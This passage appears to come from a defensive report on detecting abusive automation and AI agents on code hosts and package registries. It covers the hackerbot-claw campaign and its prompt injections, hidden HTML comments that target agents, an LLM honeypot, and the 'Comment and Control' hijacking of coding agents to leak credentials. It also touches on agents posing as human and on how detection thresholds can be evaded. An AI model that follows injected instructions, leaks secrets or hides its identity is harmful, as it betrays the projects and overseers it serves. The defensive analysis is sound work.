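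Ordinary build systems poll just as regularly. A build server may check a repository for new code every minute for years. Monitoring tools, mirrors and update bots do the same, and they vastly outnumber malware. A low coefficient therefore shows only that a program is making the requests, which is normal on a code host.

The circumstances of the requests are more informative. When a repository changes, a build server typically downloads the project and reports whether the build succeeded, often under an account that the project's owner has authorised. The project it polls also tends to have a history and other readers. Machines at twenty unrelated companies requesting the same forty-character file at the same interval are much harder to explain, though a popular program's update check can look like this too.

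The security-software company Elastic recommends a similar approach inside a company's own network. It suggests adjusting noisy rules, such as those for repeated package installations, to suit machines that build software. It also advises keeping rules for more serious outcomes active even for approved agents, such as when a program reads stored credentials or contacts an unusual destination.

### Signs of a dead drop

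A dead drop used for two-way communication has few readers, often only the attacker and one compromised machine. Writes and reads also tend to alternate, because the attacker leaves a command and the machine reads it and leaves a reply.

A platform could measure the alternation as the share of steps that switch between reading and writing. All five steps are switches in the sequence write, read, write, read, write, read, but only one of five is in write, write, write, read, read, read. Polling would distort this measure, because a machine may read the same unchanged file a hundred times before a command appears, so the platform should count only a reader's first request after each change.

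The objects are also often short-lived, because a command is useless once a machine has run it. During the Hugging Face intrusion, the two repositories that HiddenLayer found received a new object every 57 seconds on average. A dataset that grows at that rate for one night and then stops is unusual, particularly if almost nobody downloads it.

None of these signs is enough alone to show abuse. Most public repositories probably have few readers. Writes and reads also alternate when a developer saves changes and a build server fetches them, and automated tests routinely create short-lived files. A rule would need to combine the signs with other evidence, such as a day-old account or a reader and writer on networks with no apparent connection.

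A dead drop that only holds a server's address may have thousands of readers, change once in several months and stay online for more than a year. A detector built for two-way traffic would miss it, so a platform needs a separate rule for small objects that many unrelated machines read.

### Finding linked accounts

An attacker who expects to lose accounts will open several. A platform that links these accounts can remove them together, and can also detect abuse by accounts that each did too little to attract attention.

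**Shared addresses.** Two accounts that sign in from the same internet address may belong to the same person. This evidence is strong if no other account has ever used the address, but a university, a large cloud provider or the Tor network can put thousands of strangers behind a few addresses. Shared tokens, recovery emails and payment details can connect accounts in the same way, and usually only the platform can see them.

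Wiz connected ezmtebo to five earlier accounts, the first of which was active three weeks before anyone reported the campaign. All six reused the same pull request title and the same branch name prefix, followed by 12 random characters. Their email addresses came from two mailboxes, with a plus sign and a different number added before the @. Mail providers that support this deliver every variation to the same mailbox, so a platform that ignores the addition when comparing addresses would find such links immediately.

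The earliest of the six accounts opened ten pull requests in about three days, a pace an eager volunteer could match, so no sensible limit on volume would have stopped it. Searching for the branch prefix after the first confirmed case would have found the later accounts as soon as they started.

Files stored under one account can also refer to another account. In the Hugging Face intrusion, *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack* found a script stored under the account newpc360 that sent its results to a dataset under newpcQQ. The similar names suggested that the accounts were linked, but the script's destination was much stronger evidence.

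Datadog Security Labs' *Coordinated GitHub API enumeration and access token abuse* (2026) describes more than 50 "ghost" accounts that gathered information about companies on GitHub. The accounts were two to five years old and had been dormant. Each requested data about many organisations for one to three weeks, then stopped. Most requests were for public information and would have looked ordinary individually. Viewed together, the accounts stood out because they moved between the same organisations at the same time, often with similar names and the same unusual user agent, the label a program sends to identify itself.

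### What StarScout found on GitHub

The largest public test of this last idea concerns GitHub stars, which users give to repositories to bookmark them or show approval. Many developers treat a high star count as a sign of quality, so merchants sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. Some buyers want to impress investors, and others want to make malware look popular.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* describes StarScout, a tool that He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) built to find fake stars. They reasoned that a merchant selling stars can either open throwaway accounts for each order, which then do almost nothing else, or reuse accounts, which then have to star the same repositories within each delivery period.

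StarScout looks for both patterns. The low-activity test finds accounts that have starred only one repository and taken at most one other action, in the same repository on the same day. Many real people try GitHub once and leave, so the tool counts these accounts only where a repository has at least 50 suspected fake stars.

The lockstep test looks for a group of accounts $U$ and a group of repositories $R$ such that

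$$|U| \ge n, \qquad |R| \ge m,$$

and, for every repository in $R$, at least $\rho n$ of the accounts starred it within some period of length $\Delta t$. The team set $n = 50$, $m = 10$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\Delta t = 30$ days. A group therefore qualifies if it has at least 50 accounts and ten repositories, and each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. The period can be different for each repository.

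Twenty-five strangers may well star the same popular project in one month, but they are unlikely to do so together for ten projects. Because only half of the accounts need to star each project, a merchant can't avoid detection by leaving a few accounts out of each order.

Checking every possible group would take far too long, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm Facebook developed to find fake likes. CopyCatch starts from a few repositories, finds the period and accounts that fit them best, adds other repositories that those accounts starred together, and repeats. This is fast but can miss groups. StarScout also divides the data into overlapping six-month blocks, so that a campaign at the end of one block falls inside the next.

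The data covered 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. StarScout marked about 6.0 million as suspected fakes, 4.93 million of them through the lockstep test. A further step removed repositories that fake accounts had probably starred only to look normal. It kept a repository only if fake stars made up more than 10% of its stars overall and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up over half of that month's total. This left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts.

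To estimate recall, He and colleagues used a known malware network with 847 repositories and 15,672 accounts. StarScout found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. Precision was harder to measure, because nobody has a list of which stars are genuine. The team instead checked how many of the repositories and accounts were gone from GitHub by January 2025:

| | Detected by StarScout | Random comparison |
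|---|---|---|
| Repositories deleted | 90.42% | 5.03% |
| Accounts deleted | 57.07% | 3.54% |

The gap is strong evidence that StarScout detects real abuse. It doesn't measure StarScout's precision, because owners also delete repositories, and GitHub may leave a fake account online or remove a repository for an unrelated reason. If GitHub looks for similar patterns, it and StarScout would also make some of the same mistakes.

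GitHub removed a much smaller share of the accounts than of the repositories. He and colleagues suggest that StarScout may be less accurate on sophisticated accounts, or that GitHub may give priority to malware. They also found malicious repositories that had lost all their stars but were still online, presumably because GitHub had removed the fake accounts without checking what they were promoting. A platform that finds a group of fake accounts should check everything those accounts have interacted with.

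The same method could find machines that read the same dead drops if it used reads instead of stars and a window of minutes instead of 30 days. But StarScout's developers warn that its results don't justify removing anyone without further evidence, such as IP addresses, which only GitHub has. Even at 99% precision, about 180 of the listed repositories would be false positives.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

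In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw attacked open-source projects through GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a project. Some projects had jobs that outsiders could trigger with a pull request or a comment and that ran with the project's permissions. If such a job also executed content from the pull request, such as a script or text hidden in a filename, an outsider could use those permissions.

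*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), a report for the security company StepSecurity, lists seven targets, including projects from Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. The account's profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on a Claude model. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, which gives Datadog's side, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper counted 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments in nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March. Cohen counted 14 pull requests, the last on 28 February, and two later ones to a project called RustPython would explain the difference.

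The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner. In less than 45 minutes, the attacker stole a token with broad permissions, made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a malicious extension for a code editor.

Cohen and Datadog's staff measured several of the intervals:

| Interval | Time |
|---|---|
| Forking a project to pushing the first change | 11 seconds |
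| One cycle of probing a project's automated jobs | 59 seconds |
| Opening a pull request to running a command in Datadog's job | 17 and 15 seconds, in two attempts |
| Confirming that code ran in the awesome-go project to trying to steal its token | 11 minutes |
| Rewording a prompt injection that had failed | 12 minutes |

#### What stopped it

Datadog uses a language model to review every pull request, and it raised an alarm 33 seconds after the first malicious one arrived. The attacker's command had run 16 seconds before the alarm, but it failed. A second attempt 18 minutes later succeeded. Datadog's permission settings limited the damage. The attacker could create a new branch with a harmless commit but could not change the main code, and the job had no important secrets. Datadog merged a fix about 11 hours after the first attempt.

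In another project, the attacker replaced the instructions for Claude Code, which reviewed pull requests there. Claude Code recognised the prompt injection within 82 seconds, refused to follow it and warned the maintainers. It also refused a reworded version. Cohen calls this the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack at the point of execution, and Sharma calls it the only defence that held, but both give too little credit to simpler measures. Claude Code's permitted tools in that project would not have let it change files even if it had followed the injection, and Datadog's settings also held.

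Elsewhere, people closed the pull requests, in Microsoft's case after five minutes. Robinson issued a public warning on 1 March in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (2026). InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that GitHub removed the account. The removal must have come after the attack on RustPython on 2 March, and so at least two days after the Trivy takeover.

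Requiring approval before a newcomer's pull request can start a job would have stopped some of these attacks without a detector. Wiz credits this measure, among others, with protecting large projects from the prt-scan campaign a few weeks later. Fewer than 10% of the campaign's attempts succeeded, mostly against small hobby projects.

#### How much the speed shows

A person could not fork a project, write a change and push it in eleven seconds, so the timing is good evidence of automation. Cohen notes that the change was probably ready in advance, and an ordinary script could then do the rest, so the timing is weak evidence that an AI model was involved.

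Other records suggest that a person was involved. An automated job updated the account's profile page, but somebody started ten of its 69 recorded runs by hand, in four sessions at similar times of day. About half an hour after stealing the token from Trivy, the attacker reduced the updates from every 30 minutes to every five hours, perhaps to attract less attention. Cohen concludes that a human operator chose the targets and strategy while a language model wrote the payloads and handled the quick retries. Cohen's explanation fits the evidence better than Sharma's description of an autonomous bot, although a capable agent could also have made some of these decisions.

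Speed would not have been a good trigger for GitHub either, because the account was fast within each attempt but opened only about four pull requests a day, fewer than many legitimate bots. A more useful sign was that the week-old account posted comments that started automated jobs in four unrelated projects within two days. It also gave branches in several projects the same name, made up of a robot emoji and a lobster emoji.

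### What the platforms disclose

Platforms publish little about how they detect suspicious behaviour, partly because attackers could use the details to stay below the thresholds.

GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose*, written after GitHub blocked legitimate visitors by mistake, explains that the company combines fingerprints, the technical details of how a program connects, with rules specific to its own service. Of the requests with a suspicious fingerprint, GitHub blocked only the 0.5% to 0.9% that also matched those rules.

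The false positives were about three or four in every 100,000 requests. GitHub had added the rules during past attacks and left them in place after legitimate programs started matching the same patterns. It now plans to make emergency rules temporary by default. The post doesn't include the number of abusive requests the rules blocked, so nobody outside GitHub can calculate their precision.

GitHub also gives organisations some of the data they need to detect abuse themselves. Datadog Security Labs used audit logs that record the account, user agent and token type behind each request. When someone accesses a private repository, the logs also record the IP address. Datadog recommends concentrating on successful access to private data, since requests for public data are too common to investigate.

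Hugging Face says the monitoring behind its July alert uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise. That monitoring covers the company's own systems, so the alert doesn't show how well Hugging Face can recognise a suspicious account that only uploads datasets.

In their public descriptions of how they detect abuse, the package registries mainly discuss scanning and malware reports. PyPI has published some fixed rules about behaviour, such as refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old. Such rules are easy to explain to users and to test in advance, but they cover only behaviour that someone thought to prohibit.

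### Where behavioural detection fails

**Slow accounts.** According to *Beneath the Mask* (2025), JiaT75, the account behind the XZ Utils backdoor, dated from January 2021, more than three years before the backdoor. It began contributing regularly to XZ Utils in April 2022 and first merged its own pull request in January 2023. No limit on daily activity would catch this. An agent could easily work this slowly, since waiting uses almost no resources. The study considers the frequency and pace of the account's contributions unusual, but it examined them after the backdoor had been discovered.

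**Old and stolen accounts.** The ghost accounts Datadog described appeared to have several years of history, so they would have scored well on age. A long silence followed by requests about dozens of companies is suspicious, but people sometimes return to GitHub after years away. Abuse of stolen tokens is harder to detect because the accounts' history is genuine. In one campaign that Datadog followed, dozens of real users' accounts sent requests to a single organisation within minutes. This coordination revealed the abuse, but a thief who used one token at a time would not have produced that pattern.

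**Anonymous pastes.** A paste site that doesn't require accounts has no account age, earlier uploads or followers to examine. It can still measure how often machines read each paste and compare the IP addresses that pastes come from. But attackers can easily change addresses, and a dead drop that only one machine reads looks like a note someone saved for later.

Sellers of Facebook likes have avoided detection by copying realistic user activity, according to earlier research cited by He and colleagues. StarScout's settings are public, so a merchant could stay under its group-size threshold by limiting each group to 49 accounts. A platform can keep its own settings secret and change them, but an agent that can easily create accounts can test where the limits are.

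Spreading traffic over many services, as the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did, can also defeat the polling test. Suppose malware checks for commands exactly once a minute but picks one of ten services at random each time. Each service receives a request about every ten minutes on average, and the gaps between requests have a coefficient of variation of about 0.95, close to that of unrelated visitors. The one-minute pattern is visible only on the infected machine's own network or to someone who combines the ten services' logs.

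## Identifying AI agents by traces, tests and declared identity

Whether an AI agent runs an account and whether the account is abusive are separate questions. Most coding agents on GitHub do work that somebody asked for, and Lazarus and Kimsuky abused GitHub before such agents were common.

An agent's involvement is weak evidence of abuse. Agents draft more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests, so even if they wrote every abusive one, learning that an agent wrote a particular pull request would raise the probability of abuse by a factor of at most 1/0.4, or 2.5. If one pull request in 10,000 is abusive, the probability would rise to at most one in 4,000.

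Platforms have good reason to find out whether an AI agent is running an account, since they may need to reach an operator who can stop it. Recognising agents also improves behavioural checks, because two hundred commits overnight are normal for a coding agent but strange for an account that one person has used for years. A platform can look for traces in an agent's work, test whether a language model is reading its pages, or have operators declare their agents.

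### Traces in commits, files and branch names

Many coding agents sign their work. By default, Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as a co-author to its commit messages. Codex begins its branch names with "codex/". Projects also contain instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, that agents read before they begin.

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) catalogued such signs for more than 30 tools in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*. They read each tool's documentation, studied projects that used it, and tried the candidate signs as GitHub searches. They dropped any sign with too many false matches, such as the file name CONVENTIONS.md, which one agent uses but human developers use too.

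On 20 October 2025, researchers ran searches that returned 2.7 million commits with Anthropic's no-reply email address, 2.1 million matches for branches starting with "codex/" and 110,000 CLAUDE.md files. The counts are rough, and one project can appear many times. The researchers estimated that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed some trace of a coding agent.

Some signs stop identifying a particular agent within months. An AGENTS.md file used to indicate Codex, but many other agents now read it, so it shows that a project uses an agent but not which one.

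The largest search so far is a June 2026 census of more than 180 million repositories. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, looked for four types of trace in World of Code, a research archive of public project histories. To measure precision, they labeled samples by hand, and they report 495 labels, though the samples they list add up to 485.

| Type of trace | Example | Precision, October 2025 data | Precision, April 2026 data |
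|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account or email address | An OpenHands commit | 100% | 100% |
| Text in the commit message | "Generated by Replit" | 75% | 91% |
| A suffix on the developer's name | "(aider)" | 79% | 87% |
| A configuration file | CLAUDE.md | Not measured | 92% |

Some of these samples were small. The October 2025 figure for names rests on 38 commits, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 89%. Some of the false matches were people called Claude. The 92% figure for configuration files measures only how often the files were genuine. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6% also had a commit with Claude's signature. The others may have used Claude without signing, or set it up and never used it.

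#### What one signal misses

In the October 2025 data, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining the account and message signals. The account signal alone found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%, a thirtyfold undercount. The true gap is probably a little smaller, because message signatures were right only about 78% of the time in that data, excluding Replit. If that rate held for Claude Code, the undercount would be about 24-fold, which would still make the account signal nearly useless for counting.

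Commits and pull requests also reveal different agents. Khosravani and Mockus compared their results with AIDev, a separate dataset of pull requests by agents:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |

Codex usually submits its work as a pull request. When a project merges the request, GitHub can combine the commits into one, which removes the agent's name from the history. Claude Code more often commits directly under a signature.

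The mix of work also differs between pull requests and commits. New features made up 45% of the classifiable pull requests from Devin, another coding agent, but only 21% of its classifiable commits, where bug fixes were more common. A baseline of normal agent activity built from pull requests would therefore be a poor one for commits.

Robbes and colleagues found that more than 40% of projects with signs of agent use had none in their commits. Users can switch off the co-author line, and some projects' instruction files tell the agent never to sign its work. About 20% of projects with agent files keep all of them out of the public repository by listing them in .gitignore, but that file is usually public, so it still reveals the agent.

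Traces are voluntary, which is their main weakness for finding abuse. Anyone can commit under any name, as the js-logger-pack attacker did. An attacker could add Claude's signature to make a malicious commit look routine, or remove it to pass as a person. The perfect precision in the table comes from ordinary projects, where few people had a reason to pretend. The agent that argued with Sinan Can Demir on GitHub posed as a human developer, and searching for signatures would probably not have exposed it.

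Before coding agents appeared, researchers identified bots by their habits. Khosravani and Mockus cite work by Dey and colleagues, who in 2020 described bots that committed in bursts, wrote formulaic messages and changed a narrow range of files. In 2021, Golzadeh and colleagues published a labelled dataset and a classifier for comments on issues and pull requests. These habits are more useful for identifying dependency updaters than coding agents, whose code and messages vary and often appear under a developer's own name.

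Robbes and colleagues suggest looking instead for unusually thorough commit messages, frequent emojis or a sudden rise in a project's activity. They warn that such signs need careful evaluation and may stop working as models change.

### Hidden text that addresses agents

A test can reveal an agent that leaves no signature. The simplest kind on GitHub uses an HTML comment, which is hidden from people reading the displayed page but visible to an agent that fetches the raw text.

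In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text that addresses AI. Two thirds of these came from a complete collection of new issues and pull requests from June to September 2026. About 4.9 million items contained hidden text, most of it harmless, such as instructions for people filling in a form.

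Two language models, one after the other, reduced these to 13,141 candidates. GitHub had copied 7,890 of them from the projects' own templates, so the apparent authors had not written the text. The team reviewed the other 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281:

| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims a task so that others leave it alone |
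| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A request that an AI reviewer answer in Japanese |
| Restricting, identifying or trapping agents | 345 | A request to add the agent's model name |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | A fake update to the agent's instructions |

#### Requests and traps

About 32% of the 313 defensive items in the June to September collection contained requests for agents to identify themselves. The software project Fleet asks any agent that fills in its pull request form to name its tool and model. The agent did so in the pull request that Nakibly and Babo examined.

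Only 4% were traps. For example, one project's form includes a line offering automated agents a "special process" if they end the title with three robot emojis. People can see the line while editing the form but have little reason to follow it.

These requests take almost no effort to make, and a cooperative agent has no strong reason to refuse them. They are much less likely to expose an agent told to pass as human, so a project that relies on them will mostly learn about agents whose owners don't mind being known.

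#### Agents that coordinate legitimately

In a project called aidevops, an agent tries to claim a task by posting a hidden comment with its name, the time and a random identifier. It waits eight seconds and reads the discussion again. If another agent posted a claim earlier, that agent gets the task.

This is much like what OpenAI's agents did on DSEWiki, where about half the accounts had named themselves after the company. But the owner of aidevops set the system up on purpose in the project's own space. Project insiders wrote 94% of the coordination messages in the study. The frequency of these messages rose from 1.9 per million new issues and pull requests in June to 10.1 in September.

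A detector that flagged every hidden message to an AI would therefore have a precision of about 2%, even if it recognised such messages perfectly. Using a language model to pick out the attacks didn't work well either. The second model in Nakibly and Babo's process labelled 1,019 of the reviewed items as attacks, but only 32 were. It classed the other 11 real attacks as attempts to steer an agent's writing. Keyword searches also returned mostly false matches, 116 of 123 in one month's data, and many of those came from people discussing prompt injection.

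The author's relationship to the project is more informative. Thirty of the 43 attacks came from accounts other than the repository owner's. Of those accounts, 29 had no association with the project, and the other no longer exists. Outsiders also post harmless hidden text, so this signal would narrow a search for attacks but couldn't confirm one on its own.

Checking authorship matters for the coordination messages too. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 messages that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment could type an identical message, and an agent that doesn't check the author might act on it. Nakibly and Babo found no attacker who had copied a project's real format, but they did not examine whether the projects' software checks authors.

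### A honeypot for hacking agents

A honeypot is a decoy system meant to attract attackers. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe one they built for Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, to find out how often AI agents attack servers on the open internet. It looked like a vulnerable server that accepted remote logins, and it ran on ten IP addresses in various countries with sensitive-sounding domain names.

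The test combined hidden instructions with timing:

1. A visitor logs in and receives a welcome message. The message includes a note addressed to a language model, which asks it to run a meaningless command, "cat8193", before it continues with its task. Similar notes appear in files and in the output of ordinary commands.
2. An ordinary bot follows its script and ignores the note. In one version, the command also needs the name of the first US president, so a program that merely copies text from the screen fails.
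3. If the visitor runs the command, the decoy asks about its original purpose and goals. In earlier trials, agents were less willing to reveal their instructions than to run an extra command, which is why this request comes later.
4. The decoy measures how quickly the visitor replies. In the team's trials, agents using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, typically took about 1.7 seconds. People need several seconds to read and type.

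The test needs to check both reply time and whether the visitor runs the command, because most ordinary bots also replied within 1.7 seconds, and a curious person might run the command.

| Visitor | Follows the hidden note | Replies within about 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bot | No | Usually |
| Person | Occasionally | No |
| Language-model agent | Often | Usually |

In about three months, the decoy recorded 8.1 million attempts and eight potential agents. One often took more than ten seconds between commands, which suggested that it was a person who had happened to comply.

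By December 2025, the dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16.6 million attempts. Fourteen visitors had passed the instruction test, and three of those had also passed the timing test. The latest figures are in a May 2026 report on detecting AI attackers, led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). It lists over 21 million attempts as of early 2026 and the same 14 and 3 passes, so more than four million further attempts had revealed no new agents.

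The low count is reasonable evidence that few autonomous agents were breaking into random servers with weak security at the time. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, because the decoy had nothing that a capable attacker would particularly want, and the agents behind the incidents of July 2026 were after specific targets.

The test probably also misses more agents as models improve. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five current models, and four never carried out the hidden instruction. The fifth, a small, fast OpenAI model, did so in eight attacks. Those instructions were harmful, so the models might have been more likely to run a meaningless command. But the honeypot would classify a model that ignores instructions on an unfamiliar server as an ordinary bot, and one that reasons for 20 seconds before each command as a person.

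*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), a security conference paper, also bases defences on the weaknesses of language models.

Moving a honeypot to a public code host would also create false positives, because search engines, mirrors and security scanners read everything there. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect almost none from decoy servers, since nobody has a legitimate reason to visit one. A platform could instead plant a fake access key and watch for anyone who tries to use it. This might have caught the agents that collected exposed keys to fetch crime figures, but secret scanners that test the keys they find would still cause some false alarms.

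### Machine accounts, apps and trusted publishing

Operators can also declare their agents. GitHub's terms of service allow machine accounts as long as a person sets up the account, accepts the terms for it and takes responsibility for what it does. They prohibit accounts that software registers by itself. English Wikipedia is stricter and generally requires a bot's operator to get approval before the bot starts editing.

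Under GitHub's rule, the accounts that a Mythos 5 agent opened during the UK government's tests violated the terms regardless of how the agent used them. GitHub would still need to detect that software had filled in the sign-up form. Sign-up tests are meant to reveal this, but the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion tried to build programs to solve them.

A machine account with a long-lived token can do almost as much damage as a person's account. GitHub's app system is safer because a project's owner installs an app on chosen repositories and grants it particular rights, such as reading code and writing comments. The tokens it uses to act on those repositories expire after an hour. GitHub also marks the app's posts as coming from a bot, so its declared identity is visible to everyone.

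Trusted publishing applies a similar idea to package registries. The registry issues a short-lived credential only after the build service confirms which project and job requested it. This shows where the release came from, but not who wrote the code or whether somebody tricked the build system into running it.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a fuller "agent ID" that would combine a lasting identifier, a description of the agent's model, permissions and responsible organisation, and a registry where others could check these details. In their hypothetical example, a hospital's agent submits claims to an insurer. Its ID permits only this, so when the agent requests a patient's old records, the insurer blocks it and calls the hospital. The hospital checks its logs and finds that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

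### One signed web request

Anyone can put any name in a web request's user agent label. Web Bot Auth, a method promoted by the internet company Cloudflare, adds a digital signature that is very hard to fake. Suppose a company's agent wants to read a page on a package registry:

1. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a standard location on its own website.
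2. The agent's software prepares the request and lists the parts that the signature will cover. These include the registry's domain name and the address of the company's website. It adds the current time, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and a tag showing that the signature is for Web Bot Auth.
3. It signs this information with the private key and attaches the result to the request.
4. The registry reads the company's address from the request and fetches the public key, unless it already has a copy.
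5. The registry assembles the same information from the request it received and checks the signature against the public key. It also checks that the signature has not expired.
6. If everything matches, the registry knows that someone with the company's private key signed a request to this registry recently. It can then apply whatever rules it has for that company, such as a higher limit on downloads.

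Changing any signed part of a request makes the signature check fail, but the signature need not cover the whole request. If it covers only the domain name, someone who obtained a copy of the signature could use it to request a different page on the same site until it expired. Short expiry times and single-use identifiers reduce this risk.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that Web Bot Auth identifies an organisation but doesn't distinguish between its agents. Knowing the organisation would have been enough for DSEWiki's moderator. If OpenAI had signed its agents' requests, the moderator could have learned in May which company to contact, without relying on invented usernames and rented cloud addresses. Signing would have helped less in the Hugging Face intrusion, where the agents worked from a hijacked code-testing service. Their requests from there would have had no signature unless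 they could still reach OpenAI's key.

#### Adoption and the value of a missing signature

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser for its user, began signing its web requests in 2025. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI agents still operated largely without lasting, verifiable identifiers. They expect agents that run on an attacker's own hardware to remain unidentified in most cases.

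Low adoption limits what a platform can learn from a missing signature. Let $s$ be the share of legitimate agents that sign, and suppose that abusive agents never do. Then a missing signature multiplies the odds that an agent is abusive by

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

A missing signature multiplies the odds that an agent is abusive by only 1.1 if 10% of legitimate agents sign, and by 20 if 95% do. The larger factor would be useful, but if one agent in 10,000 is abusive, only about one unsigned agent in 500 would be abusive.

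Operators gain little from signing until many sites check signatures, and sites gain little from checking until many operators sign, so neither has much reason to go first. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest starting with critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks, where governments can require or encourage adoption. Code hosts and registries might also be a good place to start, since a few platforms handle most of the traffic and could offer signed agents higher limits.

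### Hijacked agents with valid credentials

The formula assumes that abusive agents don't sign, but a hijacked agent keeps its owner's credentials. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University demonstrated this with an attack called "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how they hijacked three well-known agents that projects use on GitHub:

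| Agent | Where the attacker's text was | What the agent did | The company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | Ran commands and revealed credentials as a security finding or in a log | Rated the problem critical and blocked one tool |
| Gemini CLI Action | Comments on an issue | Revealed a full access key | Added warnings to the agent's instructions |
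| GitHub Copilot Agent | A hidden HTML comment | Searched for secrets and got past a network firewall | Called it a known limitation of the design |

The first two attacks required no action from the victim, because GitHub started the agent automatically when the text arrived. The Copilot attack required someone to assign the issue to the agent.

All three agents were genuine, and their owners had chosen to use them, so they would have passed any identity check. They might also have passed a check of declared permissions, like the one in the hospital example, because a security reviewer is supposed to post its findings, and only the contents of the finding were wrong. The stolen credentials also left through GitHub itself, so the attacker needed no other server.

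Scanning what agents post could catch some of these leaks, but a scanner would have to decode any encoded text first. In July 2026, somebody hid instructions in an issue on Google's Gemini CLI project, telling the project's agent to encode a GitHub token before saving it. Nakibly and Babo explain that encoding defeats GitHub's automatic masking of secrets in logs.

Limiting the agent's rights is more dependable. An agent that sorts new issues needs to read and label them, so it can work without access to passwords or permission to change code. Guan mainly criticized the companies' fixes for leaving the agents with too much power. Google's agent kept the same tools. Anthropic blocked one tool instead of allowing only the tools a review needs, and Guan thought the attack would still work in principle with different wording, though he had not tried a full bypass.

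In the replay of the 43 real attacks, the choice of model also seemed to matter. Seven of the eight successful attacks were against a model acting as an issue-sorting agent, a job for which projects are likely to choose a small, fast model. When the researchers removed the hidden comments, none of the attacks worked. Removing all hidden comments from a real project would also delete its own coordination messages, so they recommend removing hidden text only when an outsider wrote it. The replay has limits, since each model gave a single response with simulated tools and the researchers tested none of Google's models.

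An established human account can still post attacks. For the 35 attacks whose author's account still existed, the median account age at posting was 2.8 years.

### Privacy

A lasting identifier would let websites combine their records of an agent's activity. If the agent works for one person, those records would also reveal that person's reading, shopping or medical questions. In the hospital example, the ID contains the name of the employee who authorised the agent. Someone who posts anonymously to a paste site, perhaps to expose an employer, could lose their anonymity if the site required a verified identity.

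One reply is that a platform usually needs to know only which organisation to contact. With Web Bot Auth, a website can see that a request came from a large company's agent, but only the company knows which of its millions of customers asked for it. People who run their own agents get less privacy, because a signature tied to a personal website identifies its owner. The company also has a complete record of its customers' requests.

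Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend public investment in privacy-preserving technology for agent IDs. In principle, this technology could let an agent prove that a trusted organisation had approved it without revealing which agent it was. But much of the benefit they expect from IDs comes from following one agent over time, to learn its normal behaviour and recognise it after an incident. That benefit would be lost if sites couldn't link an agent's ID from one visit to the next.

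A platform can reduce the conflict by asking for identification only for the actions that need it. It could let anyone read public pages anonymously but require an automated account that publishes packages to name a responsible operator. This rule would not have protected DSEWiki, where the agents' edits looked like requests to read pages.

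## What false positives cost legitimate automated users

Most software that runs unattended on code hosts and registries is legitimate. Much of this legitimate software behaves like the attackers in the earlier sections, so a detector that catches abuse will sometimes act against a harmless package or the account that publishes it. In 2025 and 2026, such mistakes broke builds around the world and once stopped GitHub's automation service.

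### Legitimate users who resemble attackers

| Legitimate user | Ordinary work | Signal that would flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency-update bot | Proposes the same small change to many projects | Near-identical pull requests from one account within minutes |
| Build system | Checks for new code and downloads what it needs | Requests at fixed intervals from rented cloud machines |
| Mirror | Copies every new package to another server | Bulk downloads, and uploads that contain known malware |
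| Archivist | Saves public pages and datasets before they disappear | One reader that requests everything in sequence |
| Security researcher | Posts malware samples, attack tools and lists of suspicious addresses | Matches with malware and keyword rules |
| Team of coding agents | Divides up a project's tasks and works through the night | Hundreds of commits, and hidden comments that address other agents |

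These signals come from the work itself, so legitimate users can't avoid them by being more careful. For example, a mirror that skipped suspicious packages would no longer be a complete copy.

The mirroring tool mvnpm automatically converts npm packages for Maven, the registry system for Java. In November 2025, according to the security company Xygeni, it republished an infected package from the second Shai-Hulud wave, and Maven Central removed the copy on 25 November. Removing the file was right, but banning the account that uploaded it would have been a mistake, because the tool had only copied what npm published.

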